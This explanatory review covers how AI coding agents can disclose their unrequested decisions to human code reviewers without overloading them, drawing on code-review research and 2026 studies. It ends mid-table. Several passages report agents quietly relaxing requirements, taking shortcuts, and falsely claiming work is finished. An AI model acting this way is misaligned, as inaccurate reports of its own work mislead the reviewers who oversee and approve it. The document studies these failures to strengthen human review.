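# How AI coding assistants can report their decisions to human reviewers without overloading them

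## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to judge

An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that writes or changes code for a developer. Early assistants completed the line or function a programmer was typing, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion immediately. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, without instructions for each one. On many teams, another person must then approve the result before it joins the shared code. That person usually did not watch the agent work and may not have written the request.

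### From request to pull request

In *Position*, their argument for designing coding agents around the people who use them, Wang, Yang and colleagues describe an ideal session in which a user asks for a portfolio website. The agent asks whether the site should be dark or light, sets up the project, asks which styling method to use, writes the "About" page, renders a preview and runs tests. The user likes the home page and sends the "About" page back. They complain that in practice agents tend to skip the questions and build on guesses. The user rejects the result and explains more, but the next version contains a new misunderstanding.

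Longer tasks give an agent more chances to guess. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. A minimal agent using the model GPT-5.6-Luna took an average of 49 steps per task, and the same agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash took 153. OpenHands, another agent framework, took 119 steps with GPT-5.6-Luna.

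The reviewer sees all this work as a diff, a line-by-line list of what a change adds and removes. Developers save changes in commits, each of which pairs a diff with a short message. To propose a change, someone submits one or more commits for approval as a pull request, which includes the diff and a description. In code review, the reviewer reads the pull request and can comment, ask for changes, approve it or refuse it. Approval normally lets the change merge into the shared code.

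Reviewers read code partly to find mistakes, and software can do much of that work. GitHub, which offers its own AI reviewer, still leaves some questions to people, such as whether to split a service in two or whether to fix technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) now or later. These are choices between workable options, and a reviewer can hardly judge the option in the diff without knowing something about the others.

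### Decisions, and what a diff leaves out

A decision is a choice the assistant makes between workable alternatives while producing a change. It is a silent decision if the request did not settle it and the assistant did not report it. For example, a developer might ask an agent to make file uploads retry when the network fails. The agent writes code that retries three times and then discards the file, but in its closing message it reports only that uploads now retry.

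Code that discards a file may be faultless. To object to the discarding, the reviewer has to notice it in the diff, realise that nobody asked for it, and think of an alternative, such as keeping the file in a queue. Many decisions that the assistant doesn't report, such as the name of a temporary variable, don't deserve that effort.

Agents' logs sometimes record a decision as the agent makes it. In one DeepSWE task that Wang and Zhang describe, the agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. It had to add a method called "refine" that, when some fields of the input fail to convert, repairs those fields with fresh data and preserves the good ones. The agent first planned to apply the fresh data only to the failed fields, which met the requirement. But that plan lost the original error message for any failed field that the fresh data did not cover,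 so the agent switched to merging in all the fresh data, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning log, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and the code went on to fail two of 69 tests.

Strictly, that is a breach of the request rather than a silent decision, since the request had settled the point. But it shows that a log can record an option that was considered and dropped, along with the reason, which a diff cannot. When Wang and Zhang asked agents where they had concluded that a requirement could be relaxed, GPT-5.6-Luna produced 90 such reports across 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 227 across 105. These counts are approximate because two AI systems labelled the reports and a human checked only their disagreements. Choices that the request left open are probably even more common, because a few paragraphs of instructions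 cannot specify every detail of a change hundreds of lines long.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, a proposal for richer commit messages, calls the reasoning that a commit discards its "Decision Shadow", and gives an example. A developer wants to stop users from losing their session when a login token expires. The new code catches every response in the 400–499 range, the codes with which a web server reports a faulty request, and renews the token. A reviewer with only the diff would probably find this sloppy, because that range covers many unrelated errors. The full record reads differently:

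- The login service returns inconsistent codes when a token expires, so a narrower rule would miss some cases.
- The author rejected 24-hour tokens because they violate security policy, and a timed background renewal because two processes could collide.
- Nobody tested what happens when the login service takes more than half a second to start.

With that information, the reviewer might well accept the broad rule and ask for the missing test. The example is an illustration, though. Stetsenko proposes a six-month comparison of two teams but reports no results from it.

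Assumptions are harder to recover than rejected options, because the agent may never have treated them as choices. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, describes a run in which a command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23. Without that error, the assumption would have carried over into later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studies what happens in that case, using chains of twenty requests from real project histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, largely because an unnoticed mistake became the base for later changes. A single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss. Providing that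 message is a large part of a reviewer's job, but the reviewer has to notice the problem first.

A diff can show what an agent chose without showing the alternative. An agent may add an outside library as one item in a larger plan, without asking for approval, and the reviewer sees the new library but no comparison with writing the function in-house. According to *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to whether agents disclose such choices. In *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review*, softwareguru, an engineer who once worked at Amazon's cloud division, writes that a colleague reviewing the result also has no way to know whether the developer steered the agent away from some approach halfway through.

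### Disclosure against review load

The obvious remedy is disclosure, which means telling the reviewer about a decision instead of leaving it in the diff to be found. But disclosure adds to review load, the time and attention a reviewer needs for a change and its report. If an agent listed every choice from a 150-step run, the report could be longer than the diff, and the discarded upload would be hard to find among trivial choices such as variable names. Shortening the report reduces the load only up to a point. If the report leaves out too much, the reviewer has to spend the saved time reconstructing the choices, or else approves the change without understanding them.

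A decision is worth reporting when the harm from the reviewer missing it, weighted by the chance that they would have wanted something else, outweighs the burden of reading about it. That burden includes the attention the item takes away from the rest of the report, so a true remark that is harmless on its own can still make a report worse.

Wang and colleagues offer a measure for one side of this. They define the verifiability of an agent's work as

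$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s_H, y^*)\right]$$

where $s_H$ is the human's verdict on an output, $y^*$ is the correct verdict, and $A$ measures how far the two agree. On this definition a report helps only if it moves people's verdicts towards the right ones. The formula has no term for the reviewer's time, however, and a report that raised $V$ slightly while doubling the reading would score as an improvement. A useful measure would need both.

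Agents add to the reviewer's work even before they report anything. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, Wang and colleagues found that successful fixes from the models they compared were consistently longer than the reference fixes. Tests don't always reduce the work, because when the same agent writes the code and the tests, someone has to check that the tests capture what the user wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task.

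### Review load at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how far review load can grow at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used the AI assistants Cursor and Claude Code, when, and how heavily.

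By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, against 21.2 in the first four months of 2025, which is 2.09 times as many. (This figure comes from the 564 developers with at least three active months.) How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. Developers took up the tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their baseline model is

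$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 \text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2 \text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that developer's own usual level, $\text{Adopted}$ marks months with AI use, $\text{Post}$ marks months after the announcement, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. A stricter version gives every calendar month its own baseline. With a further term for accumulated use, it implies output of 1.46 times the earlier level at April 2026 usage, which is the researchers' main estimate. Two other estimators give smaller effects of adoption, one of them statistically insignificant.

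For the people reviewing, the cause matters less than the volume. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes were also getting longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Over the study period the company's review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
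| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, and nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The logs don't record whether these reviewers read the code carefully or only glanced at it, but it seems unlikely that people with twice as many reviews to do read everything as closely as before.

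After the announcement, pull requests the company labelled AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have spent the extra time working out why the code was written that way, though the data cannot confirm this. The company kept pace partly through more human review, but mostly by shifting review to AI tools, so a smaller share of changes got a written comment from a person.

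Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not receive disproportionately many bug fixes afterward. But these measures are coarse, and they miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with no cap on tool spending and many new code repositories, so He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound. They leave open how much a person must understand before code ships.

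### The comparison with compilers

A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions. An optimising compiler also rewrites the code to run faster, and the programmer normally sees none of the choices it makes. Compiler writers therefore faced a version of the reporting problem long before coding agents existed.

In *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (2022), Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues compared AI assistants with compilers, at a time when assistants still mostly completed code. Compilers give programmers warnings and error messages that help them improve what they wrote, but "there is currently no such facility with AI programming tools", a gap the paper considered promising for innovation. An assistant works from the programmer's request, so its equivalent of a compiler warning would be a notice that the request left something open. Sarkar and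 colleagues also cite the computer scientist Tony Hoare's point that a compiler maps a program to one of a finite set of valid translations, while infinitely many programs may satisfy a specification. A request in ordinary English is looser than most specifications, so it leaves the assistant a great deal to decide.

AI coding agents now end their work with a written summary, and several tools generate commit messages, though according to Stetsenko these mostly restate the diff. At the other extreme, an add-on called git-ai links each AI-written line to the whole conversation behind it, which can run to thousands of words for one feature. Research prototypes aim for something in between. CopilotLens, from *Beyond Autocomplete* (2025), explains an assistant's code at two levels of detail. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the programmer and agent keep a shared, editable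 record of decisions.

Coding agents' ordinary summaries leave a good deal out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared what could be recovered about a task from an agent's full record and from its reports to the user, and found a gap of 34.8 percentage points across 30 successful repairs. Some summaries are also wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced "All changes are in place" when two of the page's controls still lacked the change. False claims of completion may be uncommon in current tools, since in a small test of 12 runs each, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that most of 14 agent configurations never both took a shortcut and reported the job as done.

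Ignoring an agent's decisions is riskier than ignoring a compiler's. An optimisation is supposed to leave a program's results unchanged, so a programmer who ignores the compiler's choices usually loses only some speed. A decision that an agent doesn't report can change what the program does, and a reviewer who misses it has approved the change.

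## What code review studies show about how much a reviewer can take in

Researchers studied how people review each other's code for years before agents wrote any of it. They measured several things that the designer of a report on an assistant's decisions can change: how much the reviewer has to read, what comes first, whether unrelated changes arrive together, and how much guidance and background the reviewer gets. None of these studies tested such a report.

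### What reviewers find in practice

Reviewers raise fewer serious problems than their teams expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied Microsoft teams that used the company's review tool, CodeFlow. They observed and interviewed 17 employees, mostly developers and testers, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason for review, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Of the defect comments, 65 pointed out slips in logic, such as a forgotten corner case, and only six raised a high-level problem.

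Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers miss the deeper problems because they don't understand the change well enough. Interviewees said understanding was their main difficulty, and questions and answers about changes were the second largest group of comments. The sample included only threads with at least two comments, so it probably overstates their share. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects takes the most understanding, followed by suggesting alternative solutions. Judging an assistant's decision involves comparing alternatives, so it also takes a lot of understanding.

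Reviewers believe that familiarity with the code helps a great deal. In the same survey, 91% said that files they don't know take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects, whereas a newcomer might comment on naming and style.

One way to keep reviews manageable is to keep changes small. The usual reference is a 2018 case study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites it as showing that industrial reviews almost always cover very small changes. That finding describes common practice and doesn't measure how much small changes help reviewers. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, described in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), the top three difficulties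 were getting timely feedback, the size of reviews, and understanding why someone had made the change. Only 26% of the developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review.

### Size and speed

The best-known limit on review size, 200 to 400 lines at a time, comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. SmartBear collected data from a team at Cisco for ten months, ending in May 2006. According to CMCrossroads' *code review* page, the sample included 50 developers on three continents and 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear's tool logged the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects found.

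In its own article on the results, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear reports that defect density fell dramatically once a review exceeded 200 lines. Defect density is the number of defects reviewers find per thousand lines:

$$\text{density} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{lines reviewed}}$$

If reviewers find five defects in a 100-line change, the defect density is 50 per 1,000 lines. If they find five in a 500-line change, it is 10. Density alone doesn't show whether it dropped because reviewers tired and missed defects in the longer change or because that change contained more routine code with little wrong in it.

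According to posts from 2026, the Cisco study found that defect detection fell from 87% to 28% as changes grew. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects the code contained, but logs of ordinary reviews record only the defects that somebody found. The conclusion in SmartBear's article is about defect density, which is not enough to calculate either percentage.

SmartBear's findings call for caution for other reasons too. The company acknowledges that its article presents conclusions without explaining the statistical methods or controls, and it refers readers to a chapter of its book. A blogger who read that chapter complains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that it feels like a sales pitch, since the team at Cisco ended up using SmartBear's own product. The average review size is also oddly high. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews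 gives 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, so a few very large reviews may account for much of the code.

An anonymous summary on Cacher, a site for code snippets, lists more of the study's conclusions. Reviewers did best at under 300 lines an hour, and they detected far fewer defects after 90 minutes. Changes that the author had annotated with explanations had far fewer defects, presumably because explaining the code made authors check it first. This last finding would matter most for a report on decisions, but it is only a correlation. Careful authors may be more likely to annotate, or the explanations may have reassured reviewers, who then found fewer defects. Ganssle, who reviewed SmartBear's book for the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, also found it unclear what the book meant by annotating and how that differed from decent commenting.

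A 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli provides better evidence that size matters. As di Biase and colleagues summarise it, reviewers performed significantly better on small changes and worse on long, complex ones. The experiment also measured working memory, the limited amount of information people can hold in mind while using it. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers with more working memory found more delocalised defects, which are visible only when someone compares separate parts of the code. For example, one file might discard an upload after three failed attempts, while another deletes the user's local copy as soon as the upload routine ends. Each file looks reasonable on its own, and a reviewer has to hold both in mind to see that the user could lose the data.

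The link with working memory is a correlation, since experimenters can't control how much working memory people have, and it was weak for other kinds of defect. Still, it suggests that the consequences of a decision are hardest to spot in a diff when they lie in another file, and even a reviewer who reads every line may miss them.

Data from software repositories give mixed support to the advice to keep changes small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each changing at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds. But fewer comments per file did not consistently mean more bugs. The researchers counted a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it as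 part of a bug fix. More than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files had a latent bug, compared with 35.1% in pull requests of ten files and over 59% in those of more than twenty.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. It seems at least as likely that developers make many small changes to files that were already troublesome and would have needed another fix no matter who reviewed them. The measure is also loose, because it flagged 57% of all files and identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages. These findings are correlational, so they give no reason to pad a two-file change.

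### Order

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order matters in an online experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change of five short Java files. Two of the files each contained a planted defect. In one, code that calculated a discount left out customers at membership level 2, although the comment above it included them (a corner case). In the other, a missing "break" instruction made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first and which came last, and renamed them so that the list still looked alphabetical.

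| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the corner case, the odds of finding the defect fell from 34:22 to 18:32, a drop of 64%. Participants were randomly assigned to an order, so this is good evidence of a causal effect. For the missing break, the difference was smaller and statistically insignificant, so position may have had a small effect or none. Rahman and colleagues later cite the study as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which confuses odds with probability and omits the insignificant result for the missing break. The findings also call for caution because 372 people opened the experiment, but the analysis covers only those who finished and made a minimum of effort.

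Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. Afterwards, about three quarters said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. If reviewers don't notice the effect, a warning to read everything with equal care probably won't remove it.

Fregnan and colleagues also found that, in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, later files drew fewer comments (a correlation of −0.20 between position and number of comments). The pattern persisted after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters, and whether the file was a test. It is much less clear whether more bugs escape in later files. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, and the correlation with position was only 0.022. Alphabetical position also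 depends on a project's folder names, so later files may differ in kind from earlier ones.

Alphabetical order is a poor default, but it is less clear what should replace it. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% thought it the best order, and 66% of reviewers asked for customisable order or for tools to group files that depend on each other. In 2017 Baum and colleagues proposed ordering changes by how they relate, so that reviewers don't have to work out the connections themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes a controlled trial of putting tests before the code they test. Reviewers who read tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the rest of the code.

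Experienced reviewers don't always follow a fixed order. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), researchers watched reviewers whom others had recommended as excellent, then interviewed them. These reviewers adapted how they made sense of the code to suit each change. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often starting with large diffs, tests, or files connected to the pull request's description. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that a description can influence where reviewers start.

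### Splitting a change

Developers often complain about tangled changes, which mix unrelated purposes, such as a new feature and a clean-up of old code. Di Biase and colleagues tested whether separating the parts improves review. The 28 participants, software developers and graduate students, first got to know a small Java game and then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The changes added behaviour for one of the player's enemies and reorganised the code for all of them. Half the participants received the changes as one pull request and half as two. The code contained three planted defects.

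| Outcome | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, total | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms, total | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements, total | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the drop in false alarms has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. That result is based on seven comments in total, and the researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for just the four comparisons in the table would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the p-value would be above it.

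Splitting the change into separate pull requests didn't help participants answer questions about its purpose, although they rated the split version as better organised. With 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about as long. Neither result is much evidence about splitting a thousand-line change by an agent, where the gain could be far larger.

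### Checklists and earlier comments

A report can also tell reviewers what to look for. Whether that helps depends partly on what it adds to their cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task occupies. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, distinguish three sources of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task, for example from the number of interacting parts a reviewer must consider together.
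- Extraneous load comes from unnecessary work, such as reading irrelevant information, switching between documents or searching without a pointer.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into solving the problem.

On this account, explaining a temporary variable's name in a report adds extraneous load, while linking a decision to the relevant code removes some. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether guidance of this kind improves reviews. They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India, randomly assigned them to three groups, and included 67 in the analysis. One group had no aid, one had an 18-item checklist, and one had a guided version that went through the same items class by class and method by method and highlighted the code to check. Everyone first reviewed a 31-line change with three defects, then two larger changes, one of 490 lines with nine defects and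 one of 233 lines with ten.

The researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. The guided checklist was associated with finding more defects in the small change. The plain checklist was associated with finding more defects, and finding them faster, in the 233-line change, but not in the 490-line one. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided version fails to help on complex tasks because it limits how people approach the code. Random assignment could support a causal claim, but the evidence for one is weak because the effect appeared in one task and not in the next.

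The design also favoured the checklists, because the researchers had made sure that at least one item related to each defect, which someone writing a checklist for real changes can't do. Most participants (71.6%) didn't normally review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. Participants could finish reviewing the longer changes while understanding them poorly. After reviewing the 490-line change, they scored an average of 1.45 out of 4 on questions about it.

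Contrary to expectation, participants who reported a higher cognitive load found more defects. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that novices may need to make that effort to do well. If so, a report that makes a review feel easy doesn't necessarily make it better, and asking reviewers whether they liked a report is a poor way to evaluate it.

In a 2020 experiment, Spadini and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers an existing comment about a bug would make them overlook other types of defect. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary of the results, it didn't, and the comment worked as a reminder that helped with kinds of bug developers don't usually look for. That is mildly encouraging for reports that flag a few decisions. But the comment identified a real bug, whereas an assistant may report a bad decision as a sensible one, and reviewers could respond differently to that.

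### Missing context

Reviewers' questions show what they couldn't learn from the code in front of them. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) analysed 900 review comments from three large open-source projects and sorted the questions behind them into seven broad needs. One was to know where else the program uses the methods and variables that a change declares or modifies, which a diff often doesn't show.

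The most common need across these studies is to know why a change was made. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that this was the hardest part of a review to understand. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Tao and colleagues in which professional developers ranked the rationale as the most important information about a change. An earlier study at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia found that most of the substance of review discussions was people explaining the reasons for their design choices.

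Descriptions should supply these reasons but often don't. Some of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained that authors described one change while making several. Developers said they responded better and faster when the author gave context and direction. These studies show that reviewers want the information. Reviewers would plausibly catch more problems with it, but that is untested, because the studies were observational and none randomly assigned which reviewers received the reasons.

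### Applying the findings to a report

None of these studies sets a maximum number of items for a report. The 200-to-400-line limit concerns code and has weak support, so it can't be converted into a precise word limit. A more useful guide is how long the report takes to read compared with how long the code takes to review. At 300 lines an hour, the median pull request of 61 changed lines at the company that He and colleagues studied would take about 12 minutes to review. A 600-word report takes roughly three minutes to read, so it adds a quarter to the review time unless it saves as much time elsewhere. A ten-line fix takes two minutes to review at the same speed, so the same report would take longer to read than the code. A short change therefore needs a very short report, perhaps a sentence. For a very large change, making the change smaller may help more than improving the report.

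The evidence supports putting the most consequential decision first, though this extrapolates from files to items in a report, and from an effect that appeared clearly for one of two defects. Position may hardly matter in a list of four decisions, but moving an item makes no extra work for the reader, so even a small benefit is worth having. A report can also compensate for the order of files in the diff. If the code that discards failed uploads is in the last of fifteen files, the report can name that file at the top, much as Fregnan and colleagues advise authors to signal where a review should start.

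The studies of missing context suggest that an assistant should report the reasons for its decisions and their effects elsewhere in the program. The research on working memory suggests that it should also put related facts together when they are far apart in the code. For example, "Uploads are discarded after three failures, and the local copy is then deleted" combines facts that the reviewer would otherwise have to connect across two files. Unrelated decisions probably belong under separate headings. The findings of di Biase and colleagues suggest that this separation would most likely reduce mistaken objections, but it may not help reviewers catch more real problems.

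It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI-written code, partly because the experiments measured how many people found planted defects that had a right answer. Many of an assistant's decisions have no single right answer, and none of the experiments measured whether reviewers notice a choice they would have made differently, which is probably harder than spotting a forgotten corner case.

Reviewers may also read an agent's code differently from a colleague's. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers often relied on familiar patterns or recent experience when judging unfamiliar code. Reviewers could therefore accept a questionable decision more readily when an agent writes it in a conventional style than when a colleague writes it awkwardly. Only studies of people reviewing agents' work can test this.

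Finally, human authors can answer questions. The Microsoft reviewers spoke to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases, which let them learn a lot that the description left out. When an agent wrote the code, the colleague who submitted it may not know why the agent chose one option over another, so the written report has to supply much of what reviewers used to get from a conversation.

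## How developers now check the work of coding agents

The developer who gave a coding agent its task usually checks the result first, and a colleague may then review the pull request. Most of the 2026 research on these two checks consists of surveys and interviews, which record what people say they do. One large study of review comments shows some of what they actually do, which doesn't always match what they say.

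### Checking one's own agent

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers from 25 countries in August and September 2026. All of them used coding agents, and half did so daily. They could select several ways of reviewing the code their agents produced:

| Way of reviewing agent-written code | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff | 56% |
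| Try to understand the approach behind the change | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

The most common check, comparing output with requirements, can't catch a decision the agent doesn't report. For example, the code that discards failed uploads does what the developer asked. To find out that it discards them, the developer has to read the diff or examine the agent's approach, and only a little over half of the respondents selected each of these checks.

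Reading the diff is also getting harder. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code. More than half had difficulty with large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Some of what an agent does doesn't appear in the diff. An agent may ask permission to run a command or read a file, and these actions can delete data or expose a password without changing any code. Among the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference is not significant. Approving quickly is sometimes sensible, since many actions are harmless. But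 only 20% of respondents said they log or audit agents' actions, so most don't seem to go back and check what they approved.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give a closer view of how this work proceeds. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight:

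- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent.
- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent before it writes the code. Developers drafted plans, split tasks into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the crucial few lines themselves.
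- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. These developers rarely did it, although 57% of the respondents to the later survey said they did.
- Post hoc review means checking the finished work, for example by reading the diff, running tests or asking the agent for corrections. The interviewees talked about this most.

Co-planning is the most direct way to reduce silent decisions, because choices settled in the plan aren't left to the agent. One developer learned this from a project in which the agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later, and decided differently elsewhere. But the plan usually stays in the developer's conversation with the agent, so a colleague reviewing the pull request doesn't see it unless someone copies it there.

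Developers varied widely in how closely they reviewed an agent's work after it finished. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that would never become products. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to read everything again, because the fix might have changed something else.

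### Shortcuts

The interviewees had more code than they could read, so they relied on four assumptions to review it faster. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and leave open which are safe. Each assumption has a weakness when the agent makes decisions silently.

Some developers judged the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One said he didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. But an agent can change its plan during a run, as it did in Wang and Zhang's cattrs task. A developer who had approved the original plan would have had no reason to expect code that could overwrite good fields.

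Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the designer wanted. But that guarantee is hardest to give for choices nobody thought about. For example, code that discards a file after the third failed upload would pass a test that checks whether uploads retry, unless somebody had also thought to test what happens after the last retry fails.

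A third habit was checking by eye. Developers skimmed the agent's summary, its stated reasons or the names and inputs of new functions, and looked further only if something seemed odd. One interviewee compared the agent's account of its logic with the changes and felt he could "easily eyeball it". Skimming can reveal contradictions between the account and the code, but it works badly for omissions, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Summaries also contain false claims. In the survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often see agents claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. Another interviewee asked the agent for a diagram of how data flowed through a large pull request, to check that the main parts connected properly. A diagram is better to skim than a paragraph of assurances, although the agent could get it wrong too.

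Finally, developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can make the same mistake or the same questionable choice.

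The study interviewed 17 people, too few to show how common these habits are. The interviews are more than a year old, and the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. A summary of a 50- or 150-step run can leave out much more, so checking it by eye is probably riskier now. It seems safer to design reports for developers who skim than to hope they will read more carefully.

### Reviewing a colleague's AI-written code

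A colleague who reviews the pull request usually starts with less information. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of such reviewers at a large multinational company (three of the four researchers work at Microsoft). The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran from late July to late August 2026 and drew usable responses from 2,590 people, about 9% of those invited. Many questions went to only part of the sample.

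Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees explained the shift partly by AI tools now catching many small faults, which leaves people free to think about design. They also said there is too much code to read closely, so people have to choose what to look at, and some don't have time to choose well.

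Reviewers now have to find for themselves the information they need to judge a design. In the survey, 56% said they spend more effort than before checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. 44% said authors discuss design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Some interviewees said this was because AI lets people quickly build and try out a design. As a result, a reviewer may not see a design choice until the code that depends on it exists.

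Newman and colleagues attribute some of the extra work to what they call a lack of author stewardship, where authors submit code they haven't properly read or don't understand and leave the reviewer to deal with it. One interviewee described asking an author why the code did something and being told "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another found himself coaching an agent through the human who had submitted the code, who just passed his comments along to it.

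The survey suggests that the problem is less a shortage of text than a shortage of reasons:

| What reviewers encountered | At least half the time | More often than before AI-assisted authoring | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
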